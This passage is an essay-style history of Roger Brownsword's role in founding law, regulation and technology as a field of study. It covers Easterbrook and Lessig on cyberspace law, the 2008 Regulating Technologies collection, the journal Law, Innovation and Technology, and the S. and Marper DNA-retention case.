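# Roger Brownsword and the building of law, regulation and technology as a field of study

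## Law and technology before 2008, and how Brownsword came to the subject

Roger Brownsword is a British legal scholar, a professor at King's College London and Bournemouth University, who worked first on contract law and legal theory and later on the regulation of new technologies. The field of law, regulation and technology covers how legal systems respond to inventions such as gene editing or artificial intelligence, and how governments and companies use technology to control what people do. Brownsword helped build the field through four collaborations. He and Karen Yeung edited the essay collection *Regulating Technologies* (2008). He and Han Somsen founded the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology* in 2009. He wrote the textbook *Law and the Technologies of the Twenty-First Century* (2012) with Morag Goodwin, and edited *The Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology* (2017)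 with Eloise Scotford and Yeung.

### Separate subjects

Courts dealt with new technologies long before anyone treated law and technology as a subject. In *Of Horses and Other Animals of Cyberspace*, the Tilburg law professor Ronald Leenes (2019) describes Dutch theft cases in which judges stretched or narrowed the old concept of "goods", the only things the criminal code said could be stolen. In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court convicted a dentist in The Hague who had tampered with his meter to get free electricity, reasoning that electricity has value and that people can control and transfer it. In 1996 the same court refused to treat copied computer files as goods, because their owner still had them. In 2012 it held that a virtual mask and amulet in the online game RuneScape could be stolen, since only one player at a time can have them.

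Extending existing law to cover new technologies was not always enough. When Patrick Steptoe and Robert Edwards developed in vitro fertilisation, which led to the birth of Louise Brown in 1978, British law neither forbade the technique nor expressly allowed it. The government appointed the Warnock Committee to advise, and Parliament eventually passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which set basic rules for fertility treatment and created a licensing system for embryo research.

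Scholars also studied the technologies one at a time. Internet lawyers worked on copyright, domain names and data protection. Medical lawyers and bioethicists worked on fertility treatment and embryos and, from about the turn of the millennium, genomics. Nanotechnology reached the law journals around 2005, with questions such as whether a sunscreen containing titanium dioxide particles is a cosmetic, which stays on the skin, or a drug, which goes through it. Somsen has argued that environmental law is well suited to cleaning up a river so that the salmon return, but poorly suited to dealing with a proposal to genetically modify the salmon to live in warmer water.

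Leenes describes the resulting routine somewhat wearily. A technology arrives, lawyers ask what issues it raises and which rules already apply, and they find a patchwork of general doctrines and special statutes with gaps in it. They then do the same for the next technology. Arthur Cockfield and Jason Pridmore complained in 2007 that this work was compartmentalised, with one scholar studying patent law, another studying biotechnology, and nobody looking at the wider effects of technology on law. Yeung made the same complaint ten years later, when King's College London's *School research centres celebrate milestones* quoted her calling the earlier studies "rather narrow and fragmented". She was launching the Handbook that day, so she had a reason to make earlier work look bad, and Tilburg University had run an institute for law and technology since 1994. Still, her description fits the one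 Leenes gives from the Netherlands.

### The law of the horse

Even internet law's standing as a subject had been in dispute since 1996. That year Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge who also taught at the University of Chicago's law school, spoke at the university's conference on the law of cyberspace. He borrowed a joke from Gerhard Casper, a former dean who was proud that Chicago offered no course in "the law of the horse".

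Easterbrook (1996) explained the joke in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*. Many cases concern people who sell horses, race them, give them veterinary care or get kicked by them. A student who read every kicking case would still not understand the law of torts (civil wrongs), because the principles that decide those cases come from outside them and apply much more widely. Easterbrook thought that even a future horse trader would do better to study property, torts and commercial law in general, and he took the same view of cyberspace.

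His second argument was that lawyers know little about computers and that whatever they do know will soon be out of date, so laws they tailor to the technology will probably be wrong. The copyright questions raised by photocopiers were still unsettled. He advised developing sound intellectual property law and then applying it to networks, creating clear property rights where none existed (in domain names, for instance), and letting people bargain. As Brownsword (2019) pointed out in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, this part takes up most of the paper, although the paper is remembered mainly for the horse.

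Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who had heard Easterbrook speak, spent some years on a reply. Easterbrook had said that a specialised course should illuminate the entire law, and in *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) accepted that test and tried to meet it. He argued that four kinds of constraint regulate behaviour. Law works by threatening punishment, social norms through other people's disapproval, and markets through price. The fourth, which he called architecture, is the physical world as people find it or have built it. For example, a highway and a railway line between two neighbourhoods keep their residents apart without any rule.

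In cyberspace the architecture is code, meaning the software and hardware that make cyberspace what it is. Lessig used pornography as an example. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, so a ban on sales to minors more or less works. The same ban failed online in the 1990s because the design of the network kept website operators from seeing who their visitors were. But people write code and can rewrite it, and governments can push them to. Lessig therefore rejected the view, common at the time, that nobody could regulate the internet. He also thought the lesson applied offline, where lawyers had paid little attention to design as a means of control.

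Leenes sides with the internet lawyer Andrew Murray, who thought that Lessig had pleaded special circumstances and had not answered Easterbrook's main charges. A theory of four constraints is not a body of doctrine like contract or tort. The point about design was new to lawyers, and it lasted, but it was not new outside law schools. The philosopher Langdon Winner had written in 1977 that technology is in a true sense legislation.

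Two decades later, Brownsword thinks Easterbrook's talk failed as a prediction, because courses, textbooks and research centres on internet law are now widespread. Easterbrook also expected the general principles of property, contract and tort to be enough in most cases, but legislatures, above all in Europe, have written special statutes for the internet and for human genetics. Brownsword still takes the talk seriously as advice on how to train lawyers, because they spend much of their time applying old rules to new facts.

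None of this fully answers the complaint about unifying principles, because a subject can be widely taught without having any. Lessig had offered one possible principle, that design governs conduct alongside law, but he had found it by studying a single technology.

### Rules, limiters and the regulatory environment

A speed limit helps explain the vocabulary that Brownsword and others later used. Suppose the law sets a limit of 30 miles an hour and a fine for exceeding it. The driver learns from the sign what she ought to do, but she can still drive at 45 if she is willing to risk the fine.

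Others may try to slow her down by other means. An insurer may offer a discount to careful drivers, a road safety campaign may try to make speeding shameful, and the council may build a speed bump. All of this is regulation in the broad sense of any deliberate attempt to steer conduct, whether by legal rules or by other means such as design, markets or social norms. This definition is close to one that Julia Black proposed in 2002 and that Leenes treats as relatively established. Its boundaries are unclear. A wall socket that will not take a foreign plug limits what a traveller can do, and Leenes asks whether it regulates anybody. If regulation has to be deliberate, the answer depends on what the people who chose the design were trying to achieve.

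The regulatory environment is the sum of the signals and constraints, including law, that steer people in a given setting. Brownsword explained the idea in a March 2009 lecture, which the lawyer Bill Jones reported in *Regulating Technologies* (2009) for the Society for Computers and Law. Some signals concern what is right, some what is in a person's own interest, and some what is possible. A driver may keep to 30 because a child might run out, because there is a camera on the corner, or because her car can't go any faster.

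Brownsword calls the last of these technological management, which means using design or automation to make unwanted conduct impossible, or to remove people from the activity. A speed limiter that the driver cannot switch off is an example, and so is a self-driving car, because it has no driver to break the limit. In his book *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), he classes the camera and roadside signs that flash at speeding cars as support for a rule, since the driver still decides whether to obey it. He read a 2019 European plan to put speed-limiting devices in all new cars as technological management. By his own definition, that is right only if the driver cannot override the device.

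The same book breaks the process into steps, which a speed limit can illustrate. A regulator believes that nobody should drive faster than 30 on a particular road. He could turn that belief into a rule, but instead he has carmakers build the limit into the vehicle, so that the car keeps to it regardless of what the driver wants. The driver then experiences the limit as a plain fact about her car, and she may not see the judgement behind it. William Lucy, in *Law School 2061*, a review of two of Brownsword's later books, describes what the regulator gains. A rule leaves people room to disobey and works only indirectly, by influencing their reasoning about what to do, while the limiter has neither weakness.

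In the 1970s the United States considered fitting cars with an interlock that would stop them from moving unless the occupants wore seat belts. The Department of Transportation estimated that the device would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year. Brownsword retells the story from a history by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, who found that members of Congress rejected the interlock in 1974 because they saw the private car as a private space and the device as an invasion of it. Congress put liberty ahead of the estimated benefit, which suggests that choosing between a rule and a design is more than a technical question about what works.

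### From contract law to technology

Brownsword came to that choice through moral philosophy and genetics, and turned to computers late. A graduate of the London School of Economics, he took up his first academic post in 1968, according to his King's College London staff profile, *Professor Roger Brownsword*. He taught at the University of Sheffield and wrote books on contract law. Publishers in China translate his books on technology, but he told Peruzzo, Vilaça and colleagues (2025), in *On Technological Innovation, Inequality, Regulations and Governance*, that "no one wants to read" his contract law books there.

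His legal theory matters more for what followed. With Deryck Beyleveld he wrote *Law as a Moral Judgment* (1986), and an earlier article of theirs contrasted that conception with law as "the rules of the powerful". Someone who holds that law should address people as moral agents has grounds to worry about the limiter even when it works perfectly, because it doesn't address anyone.

He drew his material from genetics. He edited *Human Genetics and the Law* (1998) with W. R. Cornish and Margaret Llewelyn, and from 2004 to 2010 he sat on the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that examines ethical questions in biology and medicine. He also advised parliamentary committees on stem cells and hybrid embryos, according to Voices from Oxford's *Prof Roger Brownsword*. In a 2004 essay he wrote about "techno-regulation", the deliberate use of technology to regulate behaviour. Leenes believes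 Brownsword coined the word.

The fullest early statement came a year later, in *Code, control, and choice* (Brownsword, 2005). Brownsword first noted that "smart" regulators already knew that criminal penalties and licensing often disappoint, and that it helps to enlist industry, pressure groups and markets as well. Regulators could also use technology, and he asked what would happen if they used nothing else. To explore this, he imagined two communities, named after Lessig's contrast between the "East Coast code" of legislators in Washington and the "West Coast code" of programmers in California. East Coast regulators use a mixture of rules, social pressure and markets, which people can disobey, but West Coast regulators handle every risk by design, so that disobedience is impossible.

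He then made the comparison more favourable to the West Coast by asking readers to assume that its regulators always mean well and will build in whatever moral code the reader prefers. These assumptions remove the usual objections about tyranny and bad rules, leaving only the loss of choice. Even then, Brownsword could not bring himself to choose the West Coast, but he could not dismiss it either, because it seemed perverse to turn down a system that guarantees good conduct.

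Brownsword (2006) tried again the next year in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*. He argued that the East Coast approach lets citizens debate what the rules should be and decide individually whether to obey them, while the West Coast approach allows neither. Using Alex, the teenage thug in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, as his villain, he looked for a middle way of dealing with him.

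One proposal limits technology to detecting offences and identifying offenders, as a speed camera does. Brownsword saw a serious problem with it. If detection is nearly certain, people will behave well out of fear, which leaves little room for doing the right thing because it is right. He admitted that fear already explains a good deal of obedience, so the change may be one of degree. The proposal also leaves Alex free to kill someone and be punished only afterwards. The other proposal lets regulators use technology to make conduct impossible, but only conduct that most seriously threatens people's basic interests. It also rules out unduly intrusive monitoring and requires an offender's informed consent to any treatment like the aversion therapy in the novel. Speeding is hard to place under this proposal because it is usually trivial but occasionally fatal. Brownsword said he had reached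 no firm conclusion.

The last footnote of Brownsword's 2005 article may be its most revealing part for the history of the field. He reports there that, while the piece was in press, his colleague Colin Scott showed him an article by the American writer Lee Tien on regulation through architecture. Tien had come from information technology and Brownsword from biotechnology. Working on different sides of the Atlantic and unaware of each other, they had reached very similar doubts about the technical fix. Two articles are limited evidence against Easterbrook's charge that the study of one technology teaches nothing general, but they are relevant because they found the same problem in two technologies.

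Brownsword brought together his work on biotechnology in his book *Rights, Regulation and the Technological Revolution* (2008). Muir Watt (2012), in *Book review*, called it an excellent synthesis of a decade's scholarship. Muir Watt took its central question to be whether complex societies should give up moral foundations and steer people by biological means instead, and traced that question to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

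In 2007, King's College London set up TELOS, a research centre on technology, ethics, law and society, on Brownsword's initiative and with the backing of the law school's dean, John Philips. Brownsword directed it until 2011, and Yeung from 2012 to 2018. According to King's College London's *Centre for Technology, Ethics, Law and Society*, its purpose is to study questions that cut across branches of law, kinds of technology and areas of policy, so that a specialist in genetics and one in surveillance might find they had a problem in common. The centre opened with an international, interdisciplinary conference at King's, which Tilburg University's *International and interdisciplinary conference launching the Centre for Technology and Law* (2007) dates to April of that year.

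## The first collection and the new journal, 2007 to 2009

The small conference took place over the Easter weekend of 2007, and Michael Kirby, a judge of the High Court of Australia, summed up. In *The Fundamental Problem of Regulating Technology*, Kirby (2008) guessed that a conference on tax law the same weekend would have filled a hall, and that even the rule against perpetuities, an old and dry topic in property law, would probably have drawn a bigger crowd. He also wrote the closing chapter of *Regulating Technologies*, the book Brownsword and Yeung produced from the conference, which Hart published in October 2008.

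Lessig gave the opening address. According to the blog post *Kirby J on Nanotechnology and the Law* (2007), the sessions then covered today's technologies (information technology and biotechnology), tomorrow's technologies (neurotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and their convergence), and finally technology as a regulatory tool. For the book, the editors dropped the division between today and tomorrow and put seven chapters on technology as a regulatory tool first, followed by seven on technologies that need regulating. The book is also more centred on law than the conference was. Stephen Minger, who had spoken about embryonic stem cells, and Bert Gordijn, who had introduced the audience to nanotechnology, have no chapters in it. Neither does Lessig, though the contributors refer to him throughout.

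### Two meanings of the title

"Regulating technologies" can mean controlling technologies, as Parliament does when it licenses embryo research, or it can mean technologies that regulate, such as a ticket barrier that stops people travelling without paying. Brownsword and Yeung organised the book around this ambiguity in their opening chapter, "Tools, Targets and Thematics". A technology is a regulatory target when regulators try to control or support it, and a regulatory tool when they use it to steer people.

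The distinction is useful because the two cases raise different worries. When technology is the target of regulation, lawyers ask what harm it might do and whether a rule written now will still fit it in five years. When technology is the regulator's tool, the danger comes from the regulator, so lawyers ask who chose the design, whether anyone can appeal against it, and whether people can still disobey.

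The book's abstract describes information, bio, nano and neurotechnologies as both challenges for policymakers and possible instruments for them. Brain scanning, the subject of a chapter by Judy Illes of Stanford, can be both. A regulator may want to control what researchers do with images of people's brains, but the police would want to use a scanner that reliably detected lies. Illes told the conference that the science had not reached that point, and that no scan can measure moral blame.

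### Barriers, filters and police

Yeung's own chapter, "Towards an Understanding of Regulation by Design", is about tools in general. At the conference she compared ticket barriers in London and Paris. Machines had replaced the staff who punched tickets on the London Underground, but passengers could still jump over the gates if they were willing to be seen doing it. Some Paris stations had installed metal gates that nobody could jump.

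Kirby confessed that he had once jumped a barrier in the Paris Metro when he urgently needed to travel but had lost his ticket and run out of money. He drew a lesson about exceptions from Yeung's example. A passenger in trouble can't get through the new gates without a ticket, and because nobody else can either, nobody has occasion to argue that the rule should allow exceptions. In his earlier articles, Brownsword had worried mainly that people would lose the chance to choose to do right. The barrier adds a more practical worry about hardship the designer did not foresee. This counts against rigid designs more than against design as such, since an operator can add a help button or keep staff by the gate.

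T. J. McIntyre, who wrote a chapter on internet filtering with Colin Scott, gave the conference a similar case. Saudi Arabia blocked websites, but it had published criteria and an appeal procedure, and a gay website had used them to get unblocked. British Telecom's CleanFeed and other European filters offered nothing equivalent. A filter at the High Court of Australia had kept Kirby's staff from opening a speech by the Archbishop of Canterbury, presumably because it mentioned homosexuality, though the Vatican's site opened without trouble. Kirby had the filter overridden, which most users can't do. The book's two categories overlap here, because a filter is a tool that the law may also have to control once people depend on it.

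Jonathan Zittrain, in "Perfect Enforcement on Tomorrow's Internet", wrote about devices that stay connected to their makers after the sale. He compared them with the punched-card machines of Herman Hollerith and IBM, which the manufacturer controlled, and feared that the years in which users controlled their own computers would be a short interval. One of his examples was an in-car emergency call system that the FBI had reportedly wanted to use to listen to drivers. The manufacturer still had access to the system, so the police could ask the company to turn it into a regulatory tool, though nobody had designed it as one.

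Ben Bowling, Amber Marks and Cian Murphy wrote about crime control, where the state was already using technology heavily. In his talk, Bowling called technology a "force enabler" for police and security agents and mentioned the "mosquito", a device meant to drive teenagers away with an irritating sound aimed at their sensitive hearing. Their chapter proposed a framework and a research agenda for studying such devices together. Criminologists have since cited it among works arguing that automation upsets the traditional model of criminal justice by combining surveillance, policing and adjudication. A speed camera already does some of this when it detects an offence and triggers the fine. The mosquito is more unusual because it requires no offence, punishes nobody and affects any teenager nearby.

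Bert-Jaap Koops of Tilburg looked for criteria that "code as law" must meet to be acceptable in a constitutional democracy. Like Lessig, he asked whether citizens will lose their sense of good and bad conduct if they no longer have to choose between obeying a rule and contesting it. When Mireille Hildebrandt described software that detects that its user is tired and starts the coffee, Brownsword exclaimed that someone should stop the world so that the anxious could get off and regroup.

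### Is law a tool?

In *The trouble with technology regulation from a legal perspective*, the last chapter in the part on tools, Gutwirth, De Hert and De Sutter attacked an assumption behind much of the book. Lessig thought that good regulation adjusts the mix of his four constraints, including law, until it produces the desired result, and that if something goes wrong, one of the four is at fault. Gutwirth and his colleagues replied that law cannot be reduced to one more "modality of regulation". Lawyers and judges, especially in the lower courts, use their own concepts to work out what a new technology means in law, case by case and at their own pace. A regulator can propose a goal to them but cannot impose it. The Dutch judges in the electricity case worked in roughly this way, without a policymaker setting them a target.

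In practice, this means lawmakers should often leave a new technology alone until it causes trouble. Matt James, who reviewed the collection for the bioethics organisation BioCentre, found this the most interesting chapter, though he noted that some readers would think waiting too risky. Gutwirth and his co-authors thought the risk worth taking, because regulating out of fear leads only to defiance, tension or contempt.

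In his closing chapter, Kirby disagrees with them on this point. One of his seven lessons is that inaction is a decision. If the law does not mention reproductive cloning, only ethics, funding and the market restrain a scientist who wants to try it, and the experiment will be over by the time a court hears a case. Kirby has the stronger argument for harms that nobody can undo. Waiting does much less harm when a court can put matters right afterwards, as it can with computer game items.

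### Keeping up with the target

Kirby knew from experience that acting early has drawbacks too. In July 1976 the Australian government asked the law reform commission he chaired for a law on human tissue transplants, and the commission delivered it within a year. In vitro fertilisation was on its way by then, but the commission left it out because it decided that this raised a different kind of question. Kirby then chaired an expert group on privacy for the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries. Between 1978 and 1980 the group drew up guidelines based on the principle that an organisation should tell people why it is collecting their information and should ordinarily use it only for that purpose. Kirby wrote that this principle "went out the window" after search engines arrived. Brownsword uses the term "regulatory connection" for the problem of keeping rules fitted to a technology that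 changes after they are made.

In his chapter on reproductive technologies, Han Somsen discussed precaution, the principle that regulators may restrict something before anyone has proved it harmful. He warned the conference about its dangers. Kirby found the arguments compelling and agreed that precaution, taken too far, encourages regulators to try to avoid every risk. He also observed that many participants were "legal libertarians" who feared premature laws more than a lack of laws, and he wanted future conferences to invite people who favour stronger regulation.

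Charles Raab and Paul De Hert asked what tools regulators have to work with. Lessig's list of four constraints was one answer, and the political scientist Christopher Hood had given another by sorting the tools of government according to the resource they draw on: information, legal authority, money or organisation. Raab and De Hert wanted to go beyond both lists by studying tools in combination. A privacy statute, an industry code and a piece of encryption software may each look weak alone, but what matters is how they work together. Raab later added that lists of tools leave out the people who use them. It is slightly surprising that De Hert also co-wrote the chapter that rejects Lessig's mix, but both chapters include the complaint that Lessig made regulation look too much like turning dials.

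Andrew Murray objected to Lessig's picture of the regulated individual as a "pathetic dot" subject to the four constraints. He argued that people online talk to one another, and that enough of these "active dots" together can change what regulators can do. His main evidence was copyright. He told the conference that consumers often reply "Do I care?" when asked whether their downloading is illegal, and that the rule stops working when enough of them feel that way.

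Murray's chapter title, "Conceptualising the Post-Regulatory (Cyber)state", adapts a phrase of Colin Scott's. In *Regulation in the age of governance*, Scott had urged scholars to look beyond state law to all the other norms and mechanisms that control people, however indirectly. Murray concluded that an internet regulator should work in a loop, an idea he took from the systems theorist Jay Forrester. The regulator intervenes, watches how users, companies and other regulators respond, and uses what it learns to adjust the next intervention. James thought the case compelling. Murray gives a good account of what makes regulation effective but says less about what makes it fair. For example, a million people ignoring copyright shows that the rule is hard to enforce, but it doesn't settle what musicians are owed.

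Hailemichael Demissie asked who would benefit from nanotechnology, a question that most discussions of it left out. He feared a "nano-divide" between those with access to the technology and those without, and wanted regulators to spread its benefits widely as well as control its risks. Regulation in this sense includes promoting a technology, as it does in the last chapter of this part, Deng Haifeng's account of renewable energy in China.

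### What was new, and what reviewers thought

Kirby called the subject "substantially a blank page" and TELOS one of the first organisations to tackle it generically. This somewhat overstated his hosts' originality, because Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, was already writing about technological change in general. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses 2007) looked at why law so often seems to lag behind such change, whatever the technology. The collection was newer in that it brought together specialists in the four technologies and gave as much space to technology as a means of control as to the control of technology.

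The collection compared the technologies less than its plan suggests. Six of the seven chapters on targets deal with a single technology or field, so readers have to work out for themselves whether the lessons of cloning apply to nanotechnology. The chapters on tools are more general, but several are about the internet. Koops, one of the contributors, was still cautious about the state of the subject soon afterwards. In his guide to it, *Ten dimensions of technology regulation*, he wrote that technology regulation "may be emerging" as a discipline.

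Reviews were slow to appear, as James noted in his own. He liked the book, found it easy for non-lawyers to read, and expected other collections to replace it as the technologies developed. Elen Stokes, in the *Modern Law Review* in July 2010, called it "an initial and novel attempt" at a systematic analysis and said it was not the last word. She found it refreshing that the book avoided the familiar arguments for making policy more scientific, although one of Kirby's seven lessons is that regulation needs good science. Ian Walden, in the *Computer and Telecommunications Law Review*, praised the writing. The publisher chose these passages from Stokes and Walden to sell the book, so they are a poor guide to its faults.

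Kirby was more critical of the conference than the reviewers were of the book. He thought it should have covered nuclear technology, climate and outer space, and included speakers from Russia, India and poorer countries, as well as professional legislative drafters. He also wanted case studies of regulation that had worked.

### A journal for the subject

In 2009 Brownsword and Somsen founded *Law, Innovation and Technology*, with Hart as its first publisher. Somsen, who was at Tilburg, came from environmental law, so the editors together covered two fields that internet lawyers rarely read.

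Brownsword and Somsen (2009) opened the first issue with a 73-page article of their own, subtitled "Before we fast forward – A Forum for debate". The subtitle describes what they wanted the journal to be, a place to argue about where new technologies were leading before everyone rushed ahead. They reused part of the phrase in a 2021 editorial, "fast forward to 2021".

Brownsword's lecture of 30 March 2009 suggests what he wanted lawyers to debate. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's abstract, its topics were what lawyers can contribute to a regulatory environment that is fit for purpose, how well law controls the risks of the four technologies, and how well it supports their research, development and distribution. The lawyer who reported the lecture for SCL also noted questions about whether regulators' aims are justifiable and whether their methods work. Such questions could be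 discussed in a computer law journal for software or a bioethics journal for embryos, but Brownsword and Somsen wanted one journal where an author could ask them about both, and could also ask what happens when technology itself is used to regulate.

Taylor & Francis, which now publishes *Law, Innovation and Technology*, makes a much bigger claim in its overview, calling it "the only journal to engage fully" with the meeting of law and technology. The overview lists three questions: how regulation affects emerging technologies, how technologies affect law, and whether regulators can rely on technology as a tool. The first and third correspond to the 2008 collection's treatment of technology as a target of regulation and as a tool for it.

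Several older journals make the word "only" hard to defend. The *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* published an article on nanotechnology policy in 2003, which Kirby cited. Warwick's *Journal of Information, Law and Technology* was narrower, but it dealt with design as a form of control. It published Vranaki's (2008) review of an earlier book by Murray that treats design, markets, self-regulation and legal rules as ways of governing the internet. *Studies in Ethics, Law, and Technology*, which started in 2007, had much the same range of subjects in its title.

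SCRIPTed, an online journal that the University of Edinburgh had run since 2004, is probably the strongest counterexample. It covered law, technology and society, from intellectual property and computing to medicine. In the same week as Brownsword's lecture, Edinburgh held a conference on the governance of new technologies in medicine, information technology and intellectual property. The keynote speakers included Jon Bing, a pioneer of computer law, and Bartha Knoppers, a specialist in the law of genetics.

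The publisher can defend its claim with the word "fully", which nobody can really test. Other journals had already brought the technologies together. Brownsword and Somsen added a standing invitation to write about technology as a means of regulation as well as a target of it, and the space for very long arguments on the subject.

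## The textbook and the Oxford Handbook, 2012 to 2017

Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) wrote *Law and the Technologies of the Twenty-First Century* for newcomers. A conference collection or a journal of long articles suits people who already know a subject but is hard to teach from. The book covers the same four technologies as the 2008 collection and again treats them as both targets of regulation and tools for it. It shares its title with a course that Brownsword taught at King's and at Singapore Management University.

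The field was too new to have a settled starting point, so Brownsword and Goodwin chose four challenges that regulators of technology have to meet and gave each its own part of the book.

### Four challenges

Brownsword and Goodwin (2012), in *Four key regulatory challenges*, define the challenges by the complaints people can make against regulators. Regulators fail on prudence if they do not take sensible precautions against the risks of a new technology. They fail on legitimacy if people judge their aims or methods illegitimate. Effectiveness is about whether their measures work. Connection covers both fitting the rules to the technology initially and refitting them when it changes.

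With genetically modified crops, for example, prudence covers the danger to people who eat them and to the environment. Someone who thinks it wrong to patent a living thing is questioning legitimacy. If farmers secretly plant forbidden seed, the ban is ineffective. If breeders invent a technique that falls outside the statute's definition of modification, the law has lost its connection to the technology.

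Brownsword had already raised three of the textbook's four challenges in his Oxford lecture of March 2009. According to SCL, he asked about legitimacy, effectiveness and regulators' connection to the technology, and whether regulation fits cosmopolitan ideals, meaning fundamental values that hold across borders. The textbook made cosmopolitanism part of its general approach, which covers national, regional and international regulation, and made prudence a separate challenge.

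Most of what Brownsword said about legitimacy concerned three groups who judge new technologies differently. "Goals people" start from a duty to innovate for the greater good, and on data protection they favour going ahead unless there is a real risk of serious harm. "Rights people" worry about human rights and will accept a project if those affected have given informed consent. "Dignitarians" think in terms of individual duty and oppose enhancing people's innate characteristics. He noted that dignitarians had said little about information technology, apart from narrow topics such as implanted devices that collect data.

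A case in the textbook's first chapter helps explain the disagreement. Harvard had applied for a European patent on the Onco-mouse, a mouse genetically engineered for cancer research. The European Patent Convention rules out patents on inventions whose commercial use would be contrary to morality, a provision that patent lawyers had mostly ignored. The philosopher Mary Warnock advised Europeans to ask whether the benefits of such work outweigh the harms and, if so, whether it still outrages people's sense of justice, rights or decency so much that the law should forbid it.

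The patent examiners weighed the suffering of the mice against progress in fighting cancer and concluded that a patent would not be immoral. Brownsword and Goodwin observe that the examiners stopped at Warnock's first question. European legislators addressed the second in a 1998 directive, which excludes patents on processes for cloning human beings and on industrial or commercial uses of human embryos. In the terms of the lecture, the examiners reasoned like goals people, and the legislators gave the dignitarians part of what they wanted.

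Brownsword's explanation of why regulation fails changed little between the lecture and the book. He told his Oxford audience that regulators may be corrupt, short of money or unclear about their purpose. The people they regulate may resist, as file-sharers did, and outsiders may disrupt a scheme that everyone inside it accepts, as spammers outside the European Union did. The textbook has a chapter on each of these causes. Another chapter, on public participation, takes up his worry in the lecture that only a small educated group can follow debates about technologies most people find hard to understand.

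The challenges overlap. A rule that has lost its connection to a technology is usually ineffective as well, and a regulator who exposes people to a foolish risk has arguably wronged them. Prudence, legitimacy and effectiveness also matter as much in regulating restaurants as in regulating gene editing, and only connection has much to do with technology in particular. The scheme is a useful checklist, but it doesn't supply the unifying principles that Easterbrook had found missing.

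### The police DNA database

*Technology as a regulatory tool* (Brownsword and Goodwin, 2012) opens with two stories from *The Times* on one day in June 2006. One was about a network of linked speed cameras that would send out penalty notices within minutes. The other was about a 58-year-old architect whom police had interviewed over a theft but never charged. They had taken his DNA as a matter of routine, and it matched samples from indecent assaults on young girls many years earlier. Brownsword and Goodwin read both reports as celebrations of the technology. They then turn to a case about what the police may keep when their suspicions are not confirmed.

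In January 2001 police arrested an eleven-year-old boy from Sheffield, known in the case as S., and charged him with attempted robbery. A court acquitted him in June. In March 2001 police arrested Michael Marper, also from Sheffield, and charged him with harassing his partner. The couple reconciled, and prosecutors dropped the case. The police refused to destroy the fingerprints and DNA samples they had taken from S. and Marper. A DNA sample consists of a person's cells. A laboratory uses it to make a profile, a sequence of numbers that the police store on a database and compare with traces from crime scenes.

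English law once required the police to destroy such material after an acquittal. Parliament changed this in 2001 after public disquiet over two cases, a rape and a murder, in which prosecutors could not use strong DNA evidence because the police should already have destroyed the suspect's profile. The new law let the police keep the material indefinitely. S. and Marper lost at every level in England. In the House of Lords, Lord Steyn doubted that keeping the material interfered with private life at all, and thought any interference was "very modest indeed".

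The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *S. and Marper v. The United Kingdom*. On 4 December 2008, all seventeen judges held that the United Kingdom had violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Hindmarsh and Prainsack (2012), in *Key issues in DNA profiling and databasing*, called the judgment "a major blow" to what was then Europe's largest forensic DNA database. Brownsword and Goodwin use the case mainly to discuss legitimacy and effectiveness, but it is also a good test of prudence and connection.

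The Court accepted that detecting and preventing crime was a legitimate aim, but objected to the means. The police could keep DNA from people of any age arrested for any recordable offence, including minor ones that carry no prison sentence. An acquitted person had few ways of getting the material removed, and no independent body reviewed the decision to keep it. The judges called the power "blanket and indiscriminate" and worried about the stigma of treating unconvicted people, especially children, like convicts.

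The government replied that keeping the samples implied nothing about anyone's guilt and served only to enlarge the database. The Court found this hard to reconcile with the rule that volunteers could have their samples destroyed on request, even though those samples were just as useful for enlarging the database. Rights people would see a further difference, since the volunteers had consented and S. and Marper had not.

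The government used statistics to argue that keeping the profiles was effective. In September 2005 the database held 181,000 profiles that the police would have had to destroy under the old law. They had linked 8,251 of these, about one in 22, to traces from 13,079 offences, including 109 murders and 116 rapes. But the figures did not show how many links had led to convictions, or that the police needed to keep everyone's DNA indefinitely. In most of the individual cases the government described, the suspect's DNA had matched a trace from an earlier crime. The police could have found such a match by checking the new profile against old traces once, then deleting the profile. The Court still accepted that the larger database had helped to detect and prevent crime.

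Brownsword and Goodwin's chapters on prudence deal with risks to health and the environment from sources such as nanoparticles. The risk with a DNA sample is what someone might do with it later. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Waller considered the fear that scientists might one day read a tendency to commit crime from stored cells. He thought the danger small, because any new use would have to comply with human rights law. Lord Steyn was also content to let later judges deal with new developments. The Strasbourg judges were more cautious. They found that keeping samples already interfered with private life, partly because the samples might later be used in ways nobody could yet predict. Destroying samples has risks too. Lord Steyn gave the example of a man who pleaded guilty to rape after the police matched him through a sample they should already have destroyed.

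As for connection, Parliament had rewritten the law in 2001 partly because DNA matching had become so useful, and the Court found that Parliament had gone too far. The government argued that other European countries' practice was a poor guide because their databases were smaller and less advanced. The Court answered that a country claiming to be a pioneer in new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance.

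In *After Marper*, an editorial for SCRIPTed, Brownsword (2009) asked whether the Court was enforcing "club rules" against a member whose law was out of line with the others', or stating a universal right to privacy. If it was enforcing club rules, the government could comply by moving just inside the limits, close to Denmark, which could keep profiles for ten years after an acquittal, or France, which could keep them for twenty-five. If it was stating a universal right, copying the most permissive neighbour would fall well short. Brownsword saw several signs that the Court was enforcing club rules, since the judges made so much of Britain's isolation, and he wanted clearer evidence before concluding that the judgment went further. He also thought it unrealistic to expect the government to comply fully and quickly.

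He was right about the Labour government. Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) report in *From law to code*, the textbook's last chapter, that it was in no hurry and seemed to want to do the minimum, although it did propose destroying all samples from unconvicted people. Labour lost the election before any new law took effect. The coalition that followed promised to implement the Court's ruling in full, and did so in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which also dealt with the spread of surveillance cameras.

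Counsel's *DNA past present future* explains that forensic analysis has begun to move from "junk" DNA to genes that can reveal intimate facts about a person's health, and that few countries have adequate law for this. New Zealand's justice minister agreed in 2021 that the country's 1995 statute on bodily samples was out of date.

### Teaching the subject

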